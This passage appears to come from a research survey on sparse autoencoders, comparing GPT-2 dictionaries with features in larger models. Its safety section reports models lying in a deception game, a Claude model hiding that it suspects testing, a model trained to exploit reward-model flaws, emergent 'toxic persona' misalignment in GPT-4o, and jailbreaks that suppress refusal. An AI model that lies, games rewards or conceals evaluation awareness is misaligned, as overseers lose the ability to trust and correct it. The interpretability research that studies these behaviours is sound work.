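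Researchers also disagree about what lies between the days on the circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moves a day's activation in Mistral 7B towards the previous day and "very late" moves it towards the next, which suggests that the model represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved the activation by similar amounts.

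The shifts also seem to have no effect on the time of day the model predicts. Using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues found that moving the activation halfway to the next day on the circle changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When they steered around the circle in layer 2, later activations changed in seven steps, with little change near each day. Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL showed a similar pattern.

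If the days of the week are seven separate states, an SAE could represent them with about seven features. Weekdays would then be a poor example of the continuous curves that Michaud and colleagues worry could use up much of a dictionary's width.

### Two accounts of addition

Ordinary addition also relies on circles, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 77.2, 98.0 and 80.5 per cent of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the activation for a number a as

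$$h(a)=C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top}$$

where the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a fitted matrix. Each period gives a circle, and the first entry increases steadily with a, so the whole shape is a kind of helix. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the one with period 10 tracks the last digit.

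On each circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 7 + 5 with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the angles are 252 and 180 degrees. They add up to 432 degrees, which is the same as 72 degrees and represents a last digit of 2. With a period of 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 25.2 and 18 degrees. They add up to 43.2 degrees, which represents 12.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by inserting the helix fit of a number's activation into a different sum. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the answer for the inserted number by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for its nine largest principal components. The helix therefore contains most of what GPT-J uses for addition. It is less complete for other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the principal components did better.

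When GPT-J solves an arithmetic problem, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them, and later MLPs turn the result into an answer. Feucht and colleagues later found circular representations with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in Llama's calendar arithmetic, along with 28 neurons in layer 18 that help compute them.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe the same kind of calculation as a "bag of heuristics". They focused on individual MLP neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. One neuron in Llama 3 8B fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, these include the correct answer, 158, and many wrong ones. A second neuron for results ending in 8 would narrow them to 158, 168 and 178, and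 a few more such rules would single out the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to explain most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic. They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic. The matching rule is fairly loose, since it requires an overlap of only 0.6 between the prompts that activate a neuron and those the heuristic predicts.

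The two accounts may describe one mechanism at different levels. A neuron that fires for results ending in 8 responds to one part of the period-10 circle, and a neuron that fires for a range of results responds to one stretch of the number line. Kantamneni and Tegmark used their helices to model the inputs to individual neurons. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic patterns as only part of the mechanism, so the accounts still differ on how much the helix explains.

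Sparse features seem to resemble the heuristics more than the helix. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of its transcoder features estimate the size of the sum, while others determine the last digit, and together they give 95. A feature for sums ending in 5 corresponds to one point on the period-10 circle, so researchers would have to study such features as a group to find the circle, as Engels and colleagues did for weekdays.

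Part of GPT-2's weakness at arithmetic may come from its training. Zhou and colleagues (2024), cited by Kantamneni and Tegmark, fine-tuned a GPT-2 model and found that periodic number representations were critical for its addition. A comparison with Gemma would also have to account for tokenization, because all the models in these addition studies read numbers up to at least 360 as single tokens, while Gemma has to combine separate digit tokens.

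### Predicting whether code will work

Claude 3 Sonnet's code-error feature fires on mistakes in code the model is reading. Tahimic and Cheng looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that predict whether the model is about to write a working program, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They used 1,000 short Python problems, recorded the Gemma Scope features at the last token of each prompt, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three of the problem's tests.

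Tahimic and Cheng selected one feature to predict failure and another to predict success. They scored each mainly by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the failure feature, precision (the share of predicted failures that really failed) was 0.703 and recall (the share of real failures that it predicted) was 0.985, giving an F1 of 0.821. The success feature's F1 was only 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no corresponding representation of correct code.

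That conclusion doesn't follow, because most of the programs fail. Gemma 2 2B solves 29.9 per cent of the problems, so always predicting failure would be right 70.1 per cent of the time and catch every failure. The table compares the features with constant predictions, calculated from the overall pass rates.

| Model | Prediction | F1 of the feature | F1 of always predicting this |
|---|---|---|---|
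| Base | failure | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Base | success | 0.504 | 0.460 |
| Instruction-tuned | failure | 0.772 | 0.762 |

The failure feature is no better than a constant prediction in the base model and barely better in the instruction-tuned one. The supposedly weaker success feature has a slightly larger advantage. The paper also reports the probability that a feature correctly ranks a random pair of one failing and one working program, which is less sensitive to the failure rate. This probability is about 0.6 for both features, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The features therefore contain some information about correctness, but too little for a useful alarm.

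Both features also seem to respond partly to form. The failure feature promotes tokens such as "None" and some foreign words. The success feature responds to formatting, so it can activate on incorrect programs that are well formatted.

Steering gave similarly mixed results. Tahimic and Cheng chose another feature that fired more often before correct programs and added its direction to the activations. This fixed 4.04 per cent of the failing programs and broke 14.66 per cent of the working ones. At Gemma's pass rate of 29.9 per cent, steering would fix about 28 programs in every 1,000 and break about 44, lowering the pass rate to about 28.3 per cent.

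Removing this direction from the model's weights broke 83.6 per cent of the working programs, compared with 19.0 per cent for a control feature. The broken answers were often empty or contained only comments. The direction clearly matters for writing code, but these failures suggest it is more likely to signal the model to start writing a program than to represent whether the code is correct.

The experiment would be hard to repeat on GPT-2 small because the model would probably solve almost none of the problems, leaving too few working programs for comparison. A fairer test for small models would use code the model didn't write, with and without errors, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude.

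### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Some questions involve two linked facts. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that it took both steps.

Researchers look for the intermediate step with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They first replace the model's MLPs with transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, gives the contribution of feature s to feature t as

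$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a_s is the value of s. The weight w depends on the direction that s writes, the direction to which t responds, and how the layers in between transmit the signal on that particular prompt. If a Texas feature has a value of 4 and its weight to a feature that promotes "Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 2. Small contributions drop out of the graph.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step.

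Open models have similar intermediate steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers 50 questions about state capitals, using individual neurons instead of transcoder features. For the Texas questions, it finds groups of neurons for Dallas, Texas, capitals and the answer "Austin". The individual neurons fit these labels only roughly. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the Austin group responds mainly to words ending in "un". The Texas step is visible without a sparse dictionary, but the neurons take more work to interpret.

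*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) measures how often the intermediate step appears in attribution graphs for 100 questions. The step is a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. A language model grouped and labelled the transcoder features in each graph, and found a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. Human reviewers found suitable features in two of the other three, so the step was present in 99 of the 100 graphs. In Haiku, changing the step changed the answer, but these results don't show that the same would happen here.

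The number of steps in such graphs isn't a fair measure of how much reasoning a model does, because a longer path in an open model could result from the type of transcoder alone. Haiku's cross-layer transcoder lets one feature write to many later layers, while the per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B may need a chain of similar features to carry the same information.

### Reasoning features and cue words

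Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) extends attribution graphs to this text by building a separate one for each step. A simpler approach is to look for individual features that fire during reasoning.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning features in a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek trained for reasoning. They noticed that reasoning models often use words that people use when thinking aloud, and proposed that these words mark particular moments in the model's reasoning. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on chats and reasoning texts, then selected the features that fire on these words. However, a feature for the word "wait" could be selected even if it had nothing to do with reconsidering an answer.

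*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests this possibility on Galichin's dictionary and on Gemma 3 dictionaries with 16,384 features. For each model and layer, Ma, Liang and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning texts from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of each feature's strongest words or phrases into ordinary text. They counted a feature as sensitive if its average value rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations and the rise was statistically significant. The table gives the percentage of sensitive features for two sets of reasoning texts.

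| Model | Layer (relative depth) | Maths reasoning | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 (50%) | 90 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 (65%) | 90 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 (79%) | 89 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 (35%) | 79 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 (46%) | 45 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 (56%) | 75 | 64 |
| DeepSeek model | 19 (59%) | 77 | 59 |

At similar relative depths, the larger Gemma model has fewer features that respond to cue words alone. From layer 17 of the 4B model to layer 22 of the 12B model, both near the middle, the percentages fall from 90 to 45 and from 79 to 56. But the results vary almost as much between layers of the 12B model, so this is only weak evidence that size has an effect.

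Ma and colleagues put 248 of the features that passed this test through a harder one. They used Gemini 3 Pro to propose what each feature detects and to write counterexamples. These were texts without reasoning that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning texts that should not activate it. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". By the paper's criteria, none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature.

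The criteria are strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a search that long might turn them up for many features that researchers consider well understood. Running the same search on a feature with an undisputed meaning, such as one for a particular language, would show how much a failure means. The result also doesn't cover groups of features, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge could represent reasoning together.

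Steering did not support the reasoning interpretation either. Ma and colleagues strengthened the three highest-ranked features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 37.9 per cent to between 13.6 and 33.3 per cent. On a set of competition maths problems, it fell for two features and stayed the same for the third.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour cue words. Suppose a reasoning text activates one direction for the word "wait" with a strength of 3. The reasoning also has a total strength (L2 norm) of 3, but it is spread evenly over 100 directions, at 0.3 each, because it varies so much between texts. An L1 penalty with λ = 2 subtracts 1 from each value and sets values below 1 to zero. The cue word keeps a value of 2 and the reasoning disappears, although both contributed equally to the activation.

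This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that, when cue words were absent, a passage-level SAE still detected most backtracking in Qwen3.5-9B while token-level SAEs missed nearly all of it. The activations evidently contain information about backtracking beyond the cue words, so the lack of reasoning features in standard dictionaries may be due more to the SAEs than to the language models.

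## Safety-relevant features

Researchers have found features for deception, bias, dangerous content and refusal in many language models. Some of these features only activate on text about a behaviour, while others help produce the model's own behaviour. For example, a feature that activates on stories about liars may not activate when the model itself lies.

### Recognising a behaviour and taking part in it

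The table lists four kinds of evidence about such features and the claim that each one supports.

| Evidence | What researchers do | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | read the texts on which the feature fires most strongly | the feature recognises a subject | whether it affects behaviour |
| Steering | strengthen the feature and read the output | the feature can cause the behaviour | whether it does so at its normal strength |
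| Ablation | remove the feature where the behaviour occurs | the behaviour depends on the feature | what else the behaviour needs |
| Held-out behaviour | record the feature in new cases with and without the behaviour | the feature tracks the behaviour | whether it causes the behaviour |

Tests on held-out behaviour need comparison cases. Suppose a "deception" feature fires on 40 of 100 lies. The feature is a useful warning sign if it fires on only two of 100 honest answers about the same subjects, but not if it fires on 40.

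GPT-2 small can have features that activate on text about lies, fraud or racism, because it was trained on web pages that discuss them. But it is a base model, trained only to predict the next token. Developers train chat models further on conversations and ratings, which teaches them to answer as an assistant and to decline some requests. GPT-2 small did not have this training, so none of its features can reflect a learned habit of refusing. It can continue a dialogue in which someone refuses to help, but a feature active there would represent a character in the text.

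There is little direct evidence from the GPT-2 family. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) studies deception in DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters), but defines it as giving a false answer when the prompt asks for one, which is closer to following instructions than to misleading anyone. The SAEs were trained on only 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, all generated by GPT-4, so a feature that separates the two sets might reflect how GPT-4 writes false statements.

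### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that had gone through chat training, so it could have both kinds of feature. They found features for security flaws, backdoors in code, slurs, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, scam emails and biological weapons.

The text that most strongly activates the more alarming features is mostly about people. A feature for "treacherous turns" fires on passages about a company that changes its behaviour once a takeover is complete and a prosecutor who is free to break a promise. A feature for biding one's time fires on passages about characters waiting for revenge. These examples show that Sonnet can detect such plots in text, but they are not evidence that it forms plots itself.

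The steering results are stronger evidence. In the table, strength is a multiple of the highest value the researchers had observed for the feature.

| Feature | Strength | Effect on Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | writes a C program that reserves one byte too few for a piece of text |
| Flattery | 5 | calls a user a genius for inventing "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 | plans in its private notes to lie to the user |
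| Scam emails | 10 | writes a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | alternates between racist text and condemning itself for it |
| Assistants in dialogue | −2 | describes itself as a person |

These steering strengths are all outside the features' normal range. Templeton and colleagues point out that the result for slurs doesn't mean Sonnet would write such text in normal use, since steering may make it do something it was trained not to do.

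The assistant feature suggests that chat training builds on features from pretraining. The SAE's training text contained no conversations in Sonnet's chat format, and in that text the feature responds to dialogue and the idea of an assistant. GPT-2 small could have a similar feature for dialogue without an assistant role of its own.

In one case study, a user asked Sonnet to forget a word, and Sonnet, without steering, claimed to have done so, although the word was still in its context. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this answer. Strengthening that feature to twice its maximum activation made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it can't forget. Strengthening a feature for honesty had the same effect. "Active during deception" would be a misleading label for what the conflict feature does, because strengthening it produced a true answer. Both results come from a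 single prompt.

When a user asked Sonnet how to make an illegal drug, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its reply was one that fires on text about drugs, theft, slurs and violence. This is some evidence that a feature that recognises harmful content can also help produce a refusal in a chat model.

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and they say their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

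### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) started with a bad behaviour and searched for the features behind it. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In one example, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

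Researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text. They also fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. After steering with the top 1,000, they kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

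The most effective of the ten features fires mainly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also fires on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules) that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The rise in the feature's value separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This was not a fully independent test, because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features.

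Many of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors, while strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a bad character because it is likely to give such answers. The model then also shows the character's other behaviour. If this is right, a feature that activates on villains in text can come to drive the model's own answers.

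The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. It became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps, each on four examples of secure code, only 0.1 per cent of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned.

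However, the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for, and a grading model could detect it easily. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But showing that these features cause misalignment required the test prompts, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and brought misaligned models close to their original rates. A search of a million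 web documents for text related to these features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues found examples for their persona features in WebText, GPT-2's training text, so GPT-2 small probably saw similar characters in training. It is an open question whether an SAE on GPT-2 small would learn a comparable feature and whether fine-tuning would strengthen it.

### Refusal and the SAE's training text

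Base models have not been trained to refuse requests, so refusal is a good test of whether an SAE captures what chat training adds. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. This "refusal direction" is a known target that an SAE should be able to describe with a few features.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared two SAEs trained on the same layer of the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B. They trained one on The Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs used the same recipe, with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens each. On the conversations, the Pile SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance and the chat SAE explained 81 per cent.

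The difference was much larger for refusal, where whether the SAE learned a feature for refusing or only one for recognising harm depended on the training text. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to describe the refusal direction better than one feature from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's most important features fire at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refuses. The Pile SAE's closest match to the refusal direction fires on harmful words such as "bomb", wherever they occur.

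Kissane and colleagues explain this by frequency. The Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so an SAE of this size is unlikely to learn a feature for them. This fits the finding in Claude 3 Sonnet that a concept needs to be common enough in the training text to get a feature.

An SAE trained on the base version of the same Qwen model using conversation data described the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model using The Pile. The base model therefore seems to already have many of the features that make up the refusal direction, even though it has not learned to refuse.

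These results come from one small model, one older SAE recipe and a single SAE per dataset. But Krzyzanowski first noticed the problem in a different model, using a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Kissane and colleagues also cite a report that SAEs for the chat version of Llama 3 8B had the most useful features for chat when trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Qwen1.5 0.5B can learn to refuse with only about four times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, so GPT-2 small's lack of refusal features is due more to its training than to its size. If a large chat model's dictionary has no refusal feature, its SAE may have been trained on too few conversations.

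*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* is a preliminary study of which Gemma Scope features produce the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. According to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025), researchers have traced earlier features that cause the refusal direction to activate, and some jailbreaks work by suppressing the same mechanism. Recognising harm and refusing are therefore separate steps, and a jailbreak can block refusal even when the model still recognises the harm.

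Gemma Scope 2 makes these steps easier to study across model sizes because its chat dictionaries were trained on the chat models' own answers. The few chat dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope were trained on pretraining text formatted as user messages. With Gemma Scope 2, a researcher can take a feature that fires before refusals in a chat model, find its counterpart in the base dictionary and see what text activates that counterpart. However, close matches are likely in any case because the dictionaries share a starting point.

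### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could detect harmful requests in practice. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a request as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, even if a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing.

The detectors were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text, for example with an instruction just to repeat it in capital letters, so a detector that responded to dangerous words would wrongly flag them.

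A linear probe on the activations scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations helped, as the refusal results suggest it would, but it closed only about half of the gap.

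Part of the problem is that the SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on the new kinds. With the SAE fine-tuned on conversations, the score on the new kinds still fell by 0.039.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, so even a perfect SAE might need many features to represent it. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Finally, a dictionary has features for misleading clues as well as for real signs of harm, and a probe may use the wrong ones.

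The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because they had helped to clean the data. One early feature that fired on question marks was among the best at separating the two sets of prompts, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. After the researchers removed such clues, the linear probe could no longer learn them either. The researchers still concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field, and gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

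### Features labelled "deception"

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with deception labels are active when models lie. They used a game in which the model secretly leads one team and the other players ask which side it is on. If the model tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

In a Gemma Scope dictionary, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the model's lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. Turning deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the model from lying, although the same method applied to a banana feature did stop it from mentioning bananas.

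These labels came from the texts that activate the features, so they may be accurate for text about deception. The experiment suggests that such features don't cause this kind of lie, but it is preliminary because some models played only twice and the labels may be wrong. Lying is also part of the game, so a model might represent it as ordinary play.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with whole sets of features. In 149 insider-trading scenarios, feature values separated the cases where a Llama model made the illegal trade from those where it refused. They interpret this as a sign of ethical decision-making. But the features that differed most concern trade execution code, securities regulation and quantity fields in data, so the separation could simply reflect how much the text is about carrying out a trade.

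*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares detectors built on SAE features with detectors built on the original activations of Gemma 2 27B. At about two-thirds of the model's depth, the SAE-based detectors scored similarly or slightly lower on most datasets. SAE features helped in some tests where deception overlapped with other safety-related signals. Together, the features evidently retain the information about deception, even if no single feature labeled as deception captures it.

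### Natural language autoencoders in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic now also uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second turns the text back into an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) first train both models on written summaries, then train them to reduce the reconstruction error. The activations reconstructed from the texts capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals.

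The output of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs less interpretation than an SAE's, and an NLA is not limited to a fixed dictionary of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that researchers have to interpret the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs.

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, partly to check whether the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 tokens in each answer and counted the answer if any explanation referred to a test. The share of such answers exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The share was 4 per cent on ordinary coding sessions. These figures are useful for comparing evaluations but don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

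Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used SAE features to check the NLAs. In one test, a code tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum, 492 instead of 491, and the model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph confirmed this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran. The NLA text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers therefore think that the model noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

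Such checks are necessary because NLAs often invent details. Their claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than their claims about its details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. The rate of false claims did not fall with training.

NLAs did better than SAEs at finding a hidden motive. AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Agents with an NLA could identify the motive without seeing the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any setting. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

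The SAE's training text matters here too. In an earlier version of this test, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on documents that described the scoring flaws and failed with one trained on other text. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned. The NLA's success also depended on the layer, since NLAs from two-thirds of the way through the model described specific habits but not the motive.

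Researchers are still developing SAEs alongside NLAs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes preliminary work on "turn-averaged" SAEs, whose name suggests that they describe a whole conversation turn instead of one token. SAEs also remain more practical for comparing large models with GPT-2 small. An NLA for GPT-2 small would start as a copy of that model, which writes poorly, so its explanations would probably be worse for reasons unrelated to the activations.

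## What GPT-2 dictionaries miss, and why

When a GPT-2 dictionary has no feature for a concept, GPT-2 may not represent the concept, or the sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have failed to learn it. A better dictionary might be enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires a different language model.

### Five reasons for a missing feature

An SAE splits each activation x into a reconstruction x̂ and an error e, with x = x̂ + e. If GPT-2 represents a concept, the information must be in x̂, in e, or partly in both. The table gives a test for each possible reason a dictionary might miss a concept.

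| Possible reason | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 never learned the concept | train a probe on the full activations | the probe does no better than guessing |
| The SAE's training text lacked it | train the SAE further on text that contains it | a feature appears |
| The dictionary is too narrow | train a wider SAE on the same text | a feature appears |
| Several features share the concept, or narrower ones absorbed it | let a probe use 20 features instead of one | the probe does nearly as well as on the full activations |
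| The concept is in the reconstruction error | run GPT-2 on x̂ without e | GPT-2 loses the concept |

Starting with the probe and then removing the error saves work. If the concept can still be detected in the reconstruction x̂, the dictionary contains it in some form, and the remaining question is how many features share it. If the concept is lost when the error e is removed, training the SAE on new text or at a greater width shows whether it could have learned the concept. If the concept stays in the error after both changes, the method itself handles it badly.

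A successful probe isn't conclusive, because it can detect information that GPT-2 never uses. For example, GPT-2's dictionaries contain features that represent the weekdays as a circle, although the model can't do weekday arithmetic. A stricter test is to change the activation and see whether GPT-2's answer changes.

The training text can cover the wrong subjects. For example, an SAE for a Qwen model learned refusal features from conversations but not from The Pile. The training text can also be too short. Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* page lists a context of 128 tokens for Bloom's layer 6 dictionary, and users have found that his dictionaries soon break down on longer texts. One can test for this by placing the same sentence at the start of a text and again after 200 tokens of unrelated text. If a feature for the sentence's content fires only at the start, the short context is the likely cause.

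### Which country a city is in

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, studied the locations of cities, a concept one can follow through most of these tests. They chose 40 cities with single-token names whose country and continent GPT-2 small could give after seeing five examples. If the model couldn't give a city's location, a missing feature could just mean that the model hadn't learned the fact.

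The evaluation used the city test from RAVEL, which copies feature values from one city to another. Copying the country features from Tokyo to Toronto should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. Copying the continent features should make it place Toronto in Asia but still in Canada. A learned mask selects which features to copy, and the score is the average accuracy on the country and continent questions.

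The paper tests four public dictionaries and two other ways of dividing up the activation, neurons and distributed alignment search (DAS). "Neurons" here means the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, not the neurons inside the MLPs. DAS is a supervised method that rotates the space until some of the new dimensions carry the country and others the continent.

The table gives layer 1 results as percentages. The last column shows how often GPT-2 still outputs the right country when it runs on the reconstruction and nothing is copied.

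| Units | Country copied: new country given | Country copied: continent kept | Average | Average when continent copied | Country known after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 72 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 73 | 95 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 45 | 56 |
| Apollo SAE, end to end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 52 | 67 |
| Apollo SAE, end to end with later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 57 | 1 |

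The DAS result rules out the first explanation, that GPT-2 never learned the concept. GPT-2 small represents country and continent in separate directions, and DAS finds them with about 95 per cent accuracy in each of the first seven layers. A dictionary with features along those directions could do equally well.

The dictionaries fail for different reasons. When GPT-2's activations are replaced with reconstructions from Bloom's dictionary, the model can no longer give the country of nearly half the cities, even before any features are copied, so much of that knowledge is in the reconstruction error. OpenAI's dictionary preserves 95 per cent of the knowledge, but copying the features for a city's country often changes its continent too, so the features mix the two facts. Ordinary feature splitting can't explain either failure, because the mask could select any number of features.

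The OpenAI dictionary's score of 73 is less impressive than it looks, because a mask that copies the entire activation could score the same. The new country would always be right, but the continent would stay right only if both cities were on the same one. If that is true of 46 per cent of the test pairs, the average is 73. When the continent is the fact to change, copying nothing gives the same average. The neuron results look much like this, since the mask copied 89 per cent of the dimensions for countries and only 12 per cent for continents. An SAE that only matches the neurons' score may therefore not separate the two facts at all.

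Context length is unlikely to be the problem, because the city comes a little over 50 tokens into the prompt. Well-known cities should also be common in OpenWebText, although lists of cities and their countries probably aren't. It's less clear whether a wider dictionary would help, because the GPT-2 series with eight dictionary widths covers only layer 8, and DAS does worse after layer 7, where GPT-2 has started to move the information away from the city token.

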